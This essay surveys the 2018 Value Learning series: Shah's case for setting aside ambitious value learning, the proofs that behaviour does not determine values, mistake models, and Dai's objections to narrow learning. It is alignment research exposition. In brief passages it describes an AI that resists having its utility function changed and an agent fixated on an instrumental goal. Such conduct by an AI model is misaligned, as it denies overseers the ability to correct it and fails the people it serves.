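# Objections to the 2018 retreat from ambitious value learning

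## What the 2018 essays proposed to give up

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system use data about people, such as what they say and do, to work out what they want, instead of having programmers write it down. Between October 2018 and February 2019, the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to build AI that does what people intend, published a series of essays called *Value Learning*. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, edited the series and wrote most of it. He argued that researchers should probably stop trying to give an AI a complete and correct account of human values and consider more modest aims. Others who had worked on the problem for years disagreed, and some continued the original project.

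### Utility functions, goals and learning from behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An AI with a utility function calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function can also score whole histories, meaning the full run of events rather than just the end state. This matters because people care how outcomes come about, such as whether a game was won fairly or by cheating, even if the final score is the same.

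The difficulty is where the numbers should come from. According to the topic page *Value Learning* on the discussion site LessWrong, Daniel Dewey suggested learning them in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea at length in the book *Superintelligence*. Dewey proposed giving the AI a pool of candidate utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the AI has observed so far. The value of an action is then an average over the pool:

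value of action *a* = Σ P(*U* | history) × (expected utility of *a* according to *U*), summed over every candidate *U*.

Suppose an AI assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that its user wants company this evening and a 70% chance that the user wants to be left alone. Inviting friends over is worth 10 in the first case and −5 in the second, so its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. Asking the user first is slightly annoying and slow, so it is worth 8 in the first case and −1 in the second. Its expected value is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.7, which is higher, so the assistant asks. As the assistant observes more of the user's evenings, its probabilities change, and the best action can change with them.

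A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, such as the company of friends. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it helps to get something else. Money is the usual example, since few people would want dollars that couldn't buy anything. Instrumental goals are often easier to observe than terminal values, but people can drop them when circumstances change.

The main technique for learning goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a score for what the system does, and the system learns behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah gave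 the example of a graduate student who procrastinates on a paper, works frantically at the end, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes people pursue their goals perfectly has to conclude something odd, perhaps that graduate students like missing deadlines. If the program instead assumes that people put off work and underestimate how long it takes, it can conclude that the student wanted to submit the paper but failed, and would welcome help with planning.

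A mistake model is an assumption about how people's behaviour departs from what they really want. Much of the later argument depends on this concept. An AI that assumes people make no mistakes will infer goals that their behaviour already achieves as well as possible, so it will at most match what they do. To do better than people by their own standards, the AI needs some account of where they go wrong.

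### The ambitious aim and the narrow one

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, published on 1 November 2018, Shah described ambitious value learning as a proposed answer to what he called the specification problem: defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system. He stressed the word "defining". A definition need not include a practical way to compute what it defines. For example, one can define the best move in a chess position as the one a search of every possible continuation would select, although no computer could finish the search. Shah likewise allowed "hopelessly impractical" schemes, with infinite computing power and as many questions to a human as the scheme requires.

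Shah then limited the discussion to an AI that maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which is an explicit part of the system and may depend on the whole history. He adopted this picture "by fiat" to see where it led, and the middle part of the series later questioned it. Writing the function by hand seemed hopeless to him because small errors in a specification can lead to bad results when a system optimizes hard for it. But machine learning, given enough data, is good at finding the right hypothesis in an enormous space. In ambitious value learning, the AI therefore learns from human behaviour a utility function that captures what humans care about. It then maximizes that function more capably than humans can, making the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

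Shah's idealized setting assumes infinite computing power and unlimited data. When a reader asked what data he meant, he confirmed that it included observing what a person does in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there. These assumptions set aside several problems that would matter in practice. A real system might act on its utility function before it had learned enough, get stuck on a poor solution, or meet distributional shift, a change in circumstances that takes it outside the conditions it learned from. Shah therefore claimed only that success at ambitious value learning would settle what an AI ought to do, not that it would make the AI safe. The assumptions also strengthen the negative case, because better hardware will not remove a difficulty that persists under them.

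It is less clear that such a function exists. The same reader pointed out that people who had lived different lives would have different values, so the simulations might never produce one consistent answer. Shah replied that he did not plan to tackle this in the series. He gave a more technical reply to the objection that no "true" human utility function exists. If one ranks every possible sequence of actions and takes the best, he argued, some utility function makes that sequence optimal, and one can call it the function to aim for. This argument works for anyone who accepts that such a ranking exists, but it leaves open whose judgement determines the ranking.

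Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (10 January 2019) defines narrow value learning as aiming for behaviour that people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to novel circumstances.

Shah took the two labels from Paul Christiano's October 2015 post *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which distinguished them by the goals the AI learns. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing those preferences alone; if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilization people would have wanted. In the meantime, it might choose steps quite unlike any the person would choose. In narrow value learning, the AI learns and helps with the user's short-term goals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug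 in a program without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognize as mistakes, but it does not replace these goals with its own idea of what would serve the user's deeper ones. Shah's version of the distinction instead concerns how the AI behaves, a difference that critics soon noticed.

### From Christiano's post to the end of the series

Christiano's 2015 post did not propose giving up either ambitious or narrow value learning. He thought that people interested in AI safety for its own sake mostly had the ambitious aim in mind, while more practical researchers had the narrow one, and that the first group had been too quick to dismiss the second group's work as irrelevant. He said the main worry about the narrow aim was that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use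 those plans, but it is not obvious that they can do so safely without the ambitious approach. He thought narrow value learning would probably go further than it seemed to at first, but added that nobody yet understood the relationship between the two approaches very well.

Shah announced the series on 30 October 2018 as a collection of the best public writing on the topic, joined by a single narrative. He was already confident that the obvious formulation of ambitious value learning faced major and possibly insurmountable conceptual hurdles, though he allowed that somebody might find one that avoided them. In the comments on the post defining ambitious value learning, he went further and said he would argue that it was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". He then corrected this slightly, saying he would mostly add posts in which other people argued for that claim or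 weaker versions of it.

The first part ran until 11 November and did what he had promised. It included Christiano's "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" and Stuart Armstrong's "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", along with two pieces on what happens when a learner starts with a wrong model of the people it learns from. The second part began on 1 December and addressed the prior question of whether a highly capable AI must maximize some utility function at all. If it does not, supplying the right function is not the only way to make it safe. The third part began on 10 January 2019. It reprinted Christiano's 2015 post and covered alternatives: narrow value learning, AI that stays uncertain about its goal, AI that follows human norms, and continuing feedback between people and machines. Shah closed the series on 3 February.

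### How far it was a retreat

"Retreat" is a fair word for what Shah recommended, since much of the early theory had been about ambitious value learning. Adrià Garriga Alonso, announcing a reading group on the series in the University of Cambridge's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), called it the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and almost the only way to solve the problem for anyone who expects AI to pursue long-term goals. Shah rejected one version of it in a December 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he regarded it as settled that nobody should use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a utility function and then optimize that function forever. He preferred AI that does what people want or mean now and adapts as their thinking changes.

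The word "retreat" fits the field as a whole much less well, because most researchers who built working systems had never pursued ambitious value learning. Shah observed in *What is narrow value learning?* that nearly all work on learning preferences, including most work on inverse reinforcement learning, already aimed at the narrow goal.

Shah closed the series by asking readers to take its strong claims as his impressions, not his beliefs. He guessed that many researchers would disagree with the claims, or at least with their strength, and admitted that he did not know what their arguments would be. One familiar argument holds that a superintelligent agent must maximize expected utility because otherwise others could exploit it. Shah, however, was close to certain that this tells us nothing useful about the systems people will actually build. But he still saw possible ways to rescue ambitious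 value learning, though they seemed difficult to him. About a year later, in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey meant to report other people's views as they would put them, he listed reasons for optimism about value learning as well as the old obstacles. A utility function might only need to be good enough for its purpose, and an AI could stay uncertain about it and keep updating on what people do.

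*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the assumption that human preferences can be represented by a utility function for an AI to optimize, and counts Shah's 2018 work among the earlier challenges to that view.

Five people matter most in what followed. Shah's doubts came partly from his own experiments, in which he tried to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. He told the Future of Life Institute that the results were somewhere in the middle, perhaps on the negative side. When Filan (2020) interviewed him about that work in December 2020, he was about to join the AI company DeepMind. Christiano went on to lead the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) spoke to him a year later. Armstrong contributed one of the best-known negative results in the series but kept the ambitious aim. Wei Dai,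 who took part in the discussions under the posts, has long been concerned with how people ought to reflect on their values. Dai has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that settling this may take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist with whom Shah worked as a student, set out his own approach in the book *Human Compatible*, which Shah summarized in a newsletter in October 2019.

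Critics of the retreat made three main objections. First, they argued that the narrower aim only postpones the hard problem, which returns as soon as AI systems make plans that people cannot judge. Second, they argued that good long-term outcomes depend on idealized values, meaning what people would value after better information and careful, uncorrupted reflection, and that an AI that learns only people's present goals will miss these. Third, they objected that "narrow" was never defined clearly enough to establish what researchers were retreating to.

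Two research programmes meanwhile kept trying to infer or construct human preferences. Armstrong presented the first, preference synthesis, in 2019 as "Research Agenda v0.9" and discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Researchers would choose the assumptions and the method of combination, and the AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's many partial preferences and combining them into one adequate utility function. The second is the work of Russell and colleagues on assistance games, which model a human and an AI that share a single goal. Only the human knows the goal, so the AI has to help while it is still learning what the goal is.

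## The case for setting the ambitious aim aside

Shah argued, using his own and other people's results, that ambitious value learning is both very hard and unnecessary. It is hard because behaviour does not determine values, because small errors in a model of human mistakes can cause large errors in the values an AI infers, and because a utility function that is set once is not corrected later. He thought it unnecessary because nobody has to build an AI around a utility function.

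### Behaviour does not determine values

Suppose a woman can have cake or salad at lunch and takes the cake every time. At least three explanations fit her behavior. The most obvious is that she likes cake and is good at getting what she likes. But she might prefer salad and be so irrational that she always picks the option she likes less, or she might have no preference and simply follow a rule of taking cake. An AI couldn't tell which explanation is true by watching her for longer, because she would make the same choice in every case. Yet an AI meant to help her should bring her salad if that is what she prefers, even though she always takes cake.

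Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same problem arises for any behaviour. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns *R* into a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, so it serves as a mistake model. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching the person.

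In these terms, the explanations of the cake-eater are:

- **Rational:** *R* is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and *p* picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Perfectly irrational:** *R* is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and *p* picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent:** *R* is 0 everywhere, and *p* produces π regardless of the reward function.

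The indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it is compatible with any reward function, and the human's behaviour rules none of them out. Acting cautiously does not protect the AI either. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible loss.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of a person contains enough information to reproduce π, because applying *p* to *R* gives π. Therefore, no explanation can be much simpler than π. But a program that already has π needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations above, so all three are close to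 the minimum possible complexity.

An explanation that people would find reasonable probably needs a lot of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what that person will pay for something. A reasonable planner would have to include the strength of this effect, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's answer may change from day to day. Even if the AI found the reasonable explanation, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function would give an explanation of almost the same length with opposite values.

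The proofs show only that the odd explanations are simple and that simplicity does not separate a reward function from its opposite, and they assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the reasonable explanation is more complex, and supported this with qualitative arguments. When Shah reprinted Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in the series, he cautioned that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the ways machine learning researchers favour simple models. He still took it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

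Shah's own experiments supported the same conclusion. He told Filan that he had trained a neural network to learn the planner and the reward function together from simulated human behaviour in small grid worlds. With no further assumptions, the network reproduced the behaviour, but a system that optimized the learned reward function earned about zero true reward on average, no better than optimizing a random one. To do better, Shah had to assume either that the simulated person was close to optimal or that he already knew the true rewards in some of the tasks.

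An obvious objection is that people work out what others want all the time. One reader of Armstrong's post described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm. That seemed reason enough to reject the explanation that the reader's behaviour was perfectly irrational. The reader argued that needing some assumptions is a weak argument against inverse reinforcement learning when so many natural ones are available. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to exclude. But a vast number of others remain, many simpler than the right one, and he thought that excluding enough of them would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. He still wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, and his later programme tries to supply the missing assumptions.

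Shah suggested to the Future of Life Institute that people can infer each other's values from behaviour because they use their own minds as a model of how others think. They do worse when the other person comes from a different culture, as he had noticed when Americans tried to understand how Indians see family expectations. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that learning values from behaviour is impossible, but the central point remains that somebody has to choose assumptions that behavioural data cannot check.

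### Small errors about mistakes can give very wrong values

"The easy goal inference problem is still hard" explains why so much depends on these assumptions. In it, Christiano imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI had to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and Christiano thought nobody was close to a general solution. Even perfect predictions only let the AI imitate the person, because it needs a mistake model to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore called the mistake model "the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, doesn't help here, because two mistake models can predict the same behaviour but class different decisions as mistakes.

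In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah objected to settling for an AI that merely matches human performance, because economic incentives would then push people towards unsafe techniques that exceed it.

Researchers could instead write down a mistake model and hope it is close enough. In a post that Shah included in the series, Steinhardt and Evans described several ways this can fail. They simulated a person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. An AI watches her and tries to infer how much she cares about finishing. If it assumes she is rational apart from random noise, it expects her to do the task either at once or not at all. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that she doesn't think the task is worth the effort. When she finishes on the last day, its estimate jumps back to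 about where it started, because it now attributes all of her behavior to noise.

Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. In an example Shah gave Filan, someone prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but takes the one on day 30 rather than wait another day for two. An AI using this model never became confident that Alice didn't care about her task.

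An AI can also be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a closed café, an AI that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An AI that thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An AI that understands the plan but gets some details wrong may score lower, so choosing the more accurate model can mean choosing the wrong values. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first AI will expect the person to ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

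Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that more detailed observation would reveal a person's plan, since people studying for an exam do not behave quite like people who enjoy studying. They found this reasonable but not reassuring, because the language models that predicted words best had mostly treated language as a simple sequence, even though linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure.

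Their hardest case was Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined circumstances. Most people would still say that he is addicted, and that an AI assistant should not keep offering him cigarettes. Even unlimited data about what Bob would do doesn't settle whether he values smoking, just as it didn't settle what the woman who always takes cake values.

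These examples explain how errors arise, but not how large or common they would be in practice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats the problem mathematically, starting from the premise that people's real behaviour is much more complex than any commonly used model. One such model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people are more likely to make better choices. By 2020 Shah had come to think it was fairly reasonable, because it allows for every action and still ranks the better ones higher. But he told Filan that it probably leads to the wrong answer when people keep making the same mistake, because it treats the mistake as something they wanted.

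Narrow value learning also has to interpret human behaviour, so it faces these difficulties too. Christiano thought they were manageable in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly accurate. That may be enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubted it would be enough for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

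### A fixed utility function gets no further feedback

Even if an AI could infer people's values as well as other people do, Shah did not want it to optimize those inferred values far into the future. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a world in which people can run as software and copy themselves. Someone who values equality today might want every person to have one vote, but in that world one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Nobody has had to think this through, so an AI that learned from present behaviour might learn a principle that people would drop once they saw its consequences.

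People's values developed in one environment and may not extend sensibly to another, a problem Shah described as distributional shift in human beings. He said social media was already affecting people in ways they had not considered. He would rather let people experience new circumstances and then find out what they want.

The interviewer asked why the AI could not keep updating its utility function. Shah thought the idea was broadly reasonable but saw two problems. An AI that maximizes its current function has a reason to stop people from changing that function, because a new one would make it pursue something else. The AI might also begin long-term plans that people could not reverse when their values changed.

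Uncertainty about the utility function does not remove the difficulty by itself either. Dewey's scheme gives the AI many candidate functions and a probability for each. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* notes that once such an AI has updated on all the information it can get, it averages the remaining candidates and maximizes the average, which is again a single function. Shah thought uncertainty could be useful for other reasons, but said most researchers did not regard it as a solution to this problem.

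Defenders of the ambitious aim can reply that a complete utility function would allow for changing circumstances, since Shah's own definition let it depend on the whole of history. He accepted that one could describe values this way. But people don't know what they would want in environments they have never experienced, so a real AI could not learn this from their present behaviour. In his idealized setting, where researchers can place a person in any simulated life, the AI would have the missing data. The argument from feedback is therefore a stronger objection to building such an AI than to the definition itself.

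Shah listed several lines of work that might still produce a good enough function. Researchers could study how the brain makes plans, or assume that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. They could also limit the damage from errors by having the AI choose at random among its best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. He declined to rate their chances while the work was still under way.

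### Coherence arguments leave other designs open

The difficulty of finding the right utility function would not justify giving up the ambitious aim if a highly capable AI had to maximize a utility function anyway. In *Value Learning*, Shah gave this difficulty as the reason to re-examine the assumption that such an AI must maximize one.

The assumption rests on coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge them a small fee for each swap until they have what they started with but less money. Agents that avoid all such losses behave as if they maximized expected utility. A superintelligent AI would presumably not let people exploit it in this way, so it must look to them like a maximizer. If its utility function is then the only thing its designers can influence, they need to get it right. Shah held this view when he entered the field.

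Shah later concluded that the coherence arguments prove far too little. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including one that gives a high score to exactly that behaviour, as in the "rational" explanation of the cake-eater. Saying that an AI will maximize some utility function therefore does not rule out any behaviour. People usually fear an AI that pursues a simple goal in every situation, and the coherence arguments do not establish that anyone will build one. Shah gave the example of a pocket calculator, which can be described as trying to give correct answers, although a real maximizer of correct answers would also protect itself from a person with a hammer.

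Shah still expected people to build AI systems that pursue goals, and thought that an AI built to maximize a simple utility function would deserve all the old worries. But if such systems exist because people choose to make them, people can try to make something else that is just as useful. He named these possibilities:

- a corrigible AI, which tries to do what its overseers want and helps them to correct it;
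- an AI that learns human norms, such as not smashing the glasses in a restaurant for fun, and follows them while it carries out a task;
- a collection of specialized AI services that keep one another in check, known as Comprehensive AI Services;
- narrow value learners that serve as parts of larger, corrigible systems and help people make progress and better decisions.

Designers could also train the people who oversee an AI to give feedback in a form that the system will interpret correctly.

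Some readers doubted that this removed much of the danger. One pointed out that other people would still have an incentive to build goal-directed AI, even if safer designs existed. Another suggested that an AI without goals might acquire them because they helped with whatever it was doing. Shah's argument does not resolve either worry, because a design can be mathematically possible even if people don't choose it or it doesn't stay as they made it. He also admitted to the Future of Life Institute that he did not yet know the concrete details of the alternative he preferred.

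### Christiano's defence of the narrow aim

Even if other designs are possible, it still matters how much an AI can achieve without a full account of human values. In a 2015 post, also hosted on Arbital, Christiano gives three reasons for thinking that narrow value learning can achieve a lot.

He began with instrumental goals that almost everyone shares, such as staying in control of one's AI systems, gaining resources and influence, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals, and it might compete almost as well as other systems while keeping the resources it gained under human control. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", which may be hard to learn. But it would not need to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users for guidance as circumstances changed.

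Narrow value learning might also help people to deliberate. People thinking about a difficult question make errors that defeat their immediate purposes, such as forgetting a consideration they meant to weigh. An AI could correct such errors without knowing what the person ultimately values. Combined with plenty of time, advisers and automated tools, this might produce much better judgements than people reach now. Christiano suggested that an outcome's value could then be defined as how valuable a person would judge it after extensive deliberation. Critics have questioned whether human deliberation deserves this much trust. Christiano's suggestion also brings narrow value learning closer to the ambitious aim than its name implies, since the process could end with a definition of a person's values.

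His last reason was bootstrapping, in which people use AI assistants to accomplish things they could not do alone. With enough help, people might form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, so they might need only an AI that helped with each short-term goal.

In the same post, Christiano made the most important concession to the other side. He wrote that people will eventually want to use machines' better long-term plans, so it was not clear whether "anything short of the maximally ambitious approach" could solve the problem researchers ultimately care about. He expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but did not claim it would be enough.

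## Doubts that "narrow" value learning had a clear meaning

Whether narrow value learning would be enough depends on how it is defined. Shah had defined it by an AI's behaviour in a limited domain, and Christiano by the instrumental goals the AI learns. A reader pointed out the difference as soon as Shah's definition appeared. Later in January 2019, Wei Dai asked Shah a long series of questions about how a system that learns only instrumental goals could work at all.

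### Two definitions that sort cases differently

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah called imitation the simplest form of narrow value learning. A program that watches a driver and copies every movement of the wheel would be an example. He chose his definition to cover systems with no explicit representation of anyone's preferences. It also covers systems that learn from people's judgements of behaviour, which can outperform their supervisors because people can often recognize a good performance that they couldn't give themselves.

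It is less clear whether copying counts as narrow value learning under Christiano's definition, because a program might reproduce the driver's movements without learning where the driver wants to go. Christiano seems to have treated imitation and narrow value learning as distinct. In an earlier post hosted on Arbital, he listed imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, separately from narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer, and approval-directed agents, which do what the user would most approve of. Shah's definition of narrow value learning covers the whole group that Christiano called "act-based agents", of which narrow value learning was only one member.

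The reader asked Shah whether he meant to use the term in a new way. Shah agreed that the definitions differed but thought both described the same thing. He would have counted imitation under Christiano's definition too, because a program that copies people well enough to work effectively in a domain would have to learn their instrumental goals. This is plausible for a very capable imitator but less so for a simple one. A program that copied a driver well enough to get through unfamiliar roadworks, for example, would need some idea of the driver's destination.

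Another comment on the same post shows that the difference can matter in practice. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y the other half, and the AI can predict the details of X but not of Y. A pure imitator will attempt Y half the time and do something senseless in those attempts. A system that infers goals can learn that X earns a reasonable reward and always do X.

Shah's definition also has a problem at the general end of the range. He ranked narrow value learners by how many situations they can handle. One that learns what food someone likes is very specific, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them is very general. At the limit, the system behaves well in every situation, which sounds like ambitious value learning. Shah admitted that he had, "annoyingly", defined ambitious value learning as a way to specify the best behaviour, and narrow value learning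 as actual behaviour. Under these definitions, the most general narrow learner requires more than ambitious value learning, because it also needs some method of producing the behaviour that ambitious value learning specifies.

Christiano's distinction is also a matter of degree, as he acknowledged in Arbital's *Act based agents*. Someone who uses a machine to choose a chess move may have preferences about the move itself, keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect that winning would bring to a research team, and living a fulfilling life. They may also have narrower preferences about each step of the machine's search. Christiano wrote that it was not really clear what "narrow" meant here, or at what point on the scale an AI's errors become dangerous.

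A reader of a later essay in the series understood the distinction in yet another way, as being about how much human feedback the AI needs. The reader suggested separating this from how many of a person's values the AI learns. Shah replied that the two are connected, since an AI that acts alone for centuries and has learned only instrumental goals must keep getting feedback because those goals will change.

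### How would the AI know that dollars had lost their value?

Dai started with this last problem. Dai would stop valuing US dollars if they could no longer be used to buy anything, and asked how an AI that had learned to value them would find out about the change. Shah answered that by default it would not. Someone would have to actively keep the AI doing what its user wanted, and he knew of no literature on how to do that.

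Dai then asked who would have to notice the problem. If the dollar were about to collapse, would the user have to foresee that the AI might sell all their other possessions for dollars, and give it more data first? Or would the AI know when to ask, and if so, what would it do while the user was asleep? Shah thought an AI could probably work out when it needed more data and carry on as before in the meantime, because he imagined people's priorities shifting slightly rather than changing so suddenly that following the old ones would be catastrophic. Errors would build up if the AI never adjusted, but it would not have to adjust at once.

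That answer fits many everyday changes, but it doesn't fit Dai's example. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that what people find instrumentally valuable changes with their beliefs, and beliefs can change in a morning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats a learned reward function as a record of how a person in a particular state of mind would evaluate things. Running the same learning method on that person later may give a different function. Ambitious learners have this problem too, but an AI that knew why its user wanted the dollars could at least predict that the user would stop wanting them.

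Selling everything for dollars would be a case of treating a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, worked out how badly this can go in a simple model with three states. From a common state, where the reward is 0, the AI can try to reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and then a goal state, where the reward is a large amount *M*. It then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε.

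Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the AI has wrongly learned that the instrumental state is worth 5 in itself. By its estimate, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. So the AI stays there forever, and the person loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

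Marklund and colleagues proved that in this model even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst result if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They also showed that a common way of learning from people's choices can produce this confusion, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later. They described an AI that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

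The proof covers only the three-state model. The paper predicts similar trouble wherever an AI can rarely reach the real goal but can return to a valued means as often as it likes. A narrow learner is particularly exposed because it is supposed to learn instrumental goals. The danger is smaller if the AI treats each goal as a task that ends, such as booking one appointment, rather than as something to accumulate.

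Dai also asked whether there was a mathematical theory of instrumental value learning that practical systems could approximate more closely over time. Shah didn't know of one, but said he would like to analyse a version of the assistance game in which the human's goal changes for outside reasons. He thought this was clearly the wrong model, though, and would break down once the AI could predict the changes.

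*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies something close to this. A human and an assistant play repeated rounds, and the human's preference may change each round. The assistant sees only what the human does, then acts, and both receive the same reward. The model shows how an assistant can keep up with changing preferences, but it fixes the list of possible preferences in advance and has the human act in every round. It therefore doesn't cover Dai's sleeping user, who gives no signal when the currency collapses.

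### Resources and options

Shah had mentioned that one of his own instrumental goals was to acquire resources and so influence the future. Dai saw two ways an AI could learn this. It could list the resources a person values, with a price per gram for each under the circumstances it has already seen. That would be fairly easy to learn but would not carry over to new situations. Or it could learn "resources" as a general concept, so that it could recognize new kinds of resources and decide how much of one to trade for another. Dai thought learning the general concept would be very useful, leaving aside separate worries about whether people themselves can be trusted in new circumstances, but doubted that an AI could do it without at least a rough idea of what the resources were for.

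Shah said he had the general concept in mind, and thought it reasonable to imagine AI systems that could learn such things about as well as people do. Dai was much more sceptical, because people usually have a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values and use it to work out each other's smaller goals. For example, a new assistant who has never seen a particular kind of mining permit can guess whether the boss will want one from what the boss is trying to build.

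The same difficulty arose over what the AI should do when it was unsure. Shah suggested that it would preserve option value by avoiding closing off choices its user might later want. He hoped it would do this as a result of trying to help, without anyone having to program it in. Dai suspected that option value would be especially hard to learn from examples, and compared it to a big multiplication table. Someone who understands multiplication can fill in the whole table and extend it to new numbers, but someone who doesn't has to learn each entry as a separate fact.

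Terminal values, a person's ultimate aims, correspond to multiplication in this comparison. An AI that knows them can work out which options are worth keeping. Without them, it might learn only that people keep receipts, avoid offending former employers and hold some cash. It could not tell when one of these habits had stopped being useful. For example, holding cash no longer keeps options open if the currency collapses.

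Shah replied that the AI would not have to learn option value as a separate preference. If you are trying to help someone and don't know what they want, keeping their options open is almost always a good idea. But he conceded that this might fail for instrumental goals over a short period, when betting on the most likely goal could be better. Suppose a train ticket costs $100, or $130 with a refund, and there is a 30% chance that the user will cancel next month. The refundable ticket is the better buy, because its expected cost is 0.7 × $130 = $91. An assistant that looks only at this week's spending will choose the $100 ticket.

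Dai asked what a narrow learner would be uncertain about, since it was not supposed to be learning long-term terminal goals. If it could handle uncertainty about long-term instrumental goals, Dai asked, why could it not learn terminal goals as well? Dai added that the AI had no intuitive notion of "helping someone", only the algorithm its designers had given it. Shah said that he was speculating about what such systems might do, and that the answer would depend heavily on how people built them.

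Later research gives Shah's side some support. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that widens a person's options without working out what they want. It maximizes a measure of how strongly the person's current actions affect what happens later. For example, it might move an obstacle out of someone's way without knowing where they are going. The method worked in small grid worlds and in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*.

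This shows that an AI can preserve options without a list of terminal values. But the mathematical guarantee that preserving options helps people get what they want assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are not spread evenly, and an assistant with limited time has to choose which options to preserve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also avoids relying on people's actual goals, but still needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave.

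Recent work also doesn't suggest that designers can count on this caution to emerge by itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes it an explicit rule: the less confident an AI is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve the person's ability to shape their own future. The rule has to cover the person's mind as well as their circumstances, because talking to an AI can change what people believe and want.

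### Where Shah ended up

Dai eventually suggested another reading of Shah's position, in which the AI might learn about terminal values as well as a person could, but use that knowledge only to understand people's more immediate goals, as a human assistant does with an employer. On this reading, narrow value learning would be a way to write corrigibility, the disposition to help one's overseers stay in control, as an explicit algorithm.

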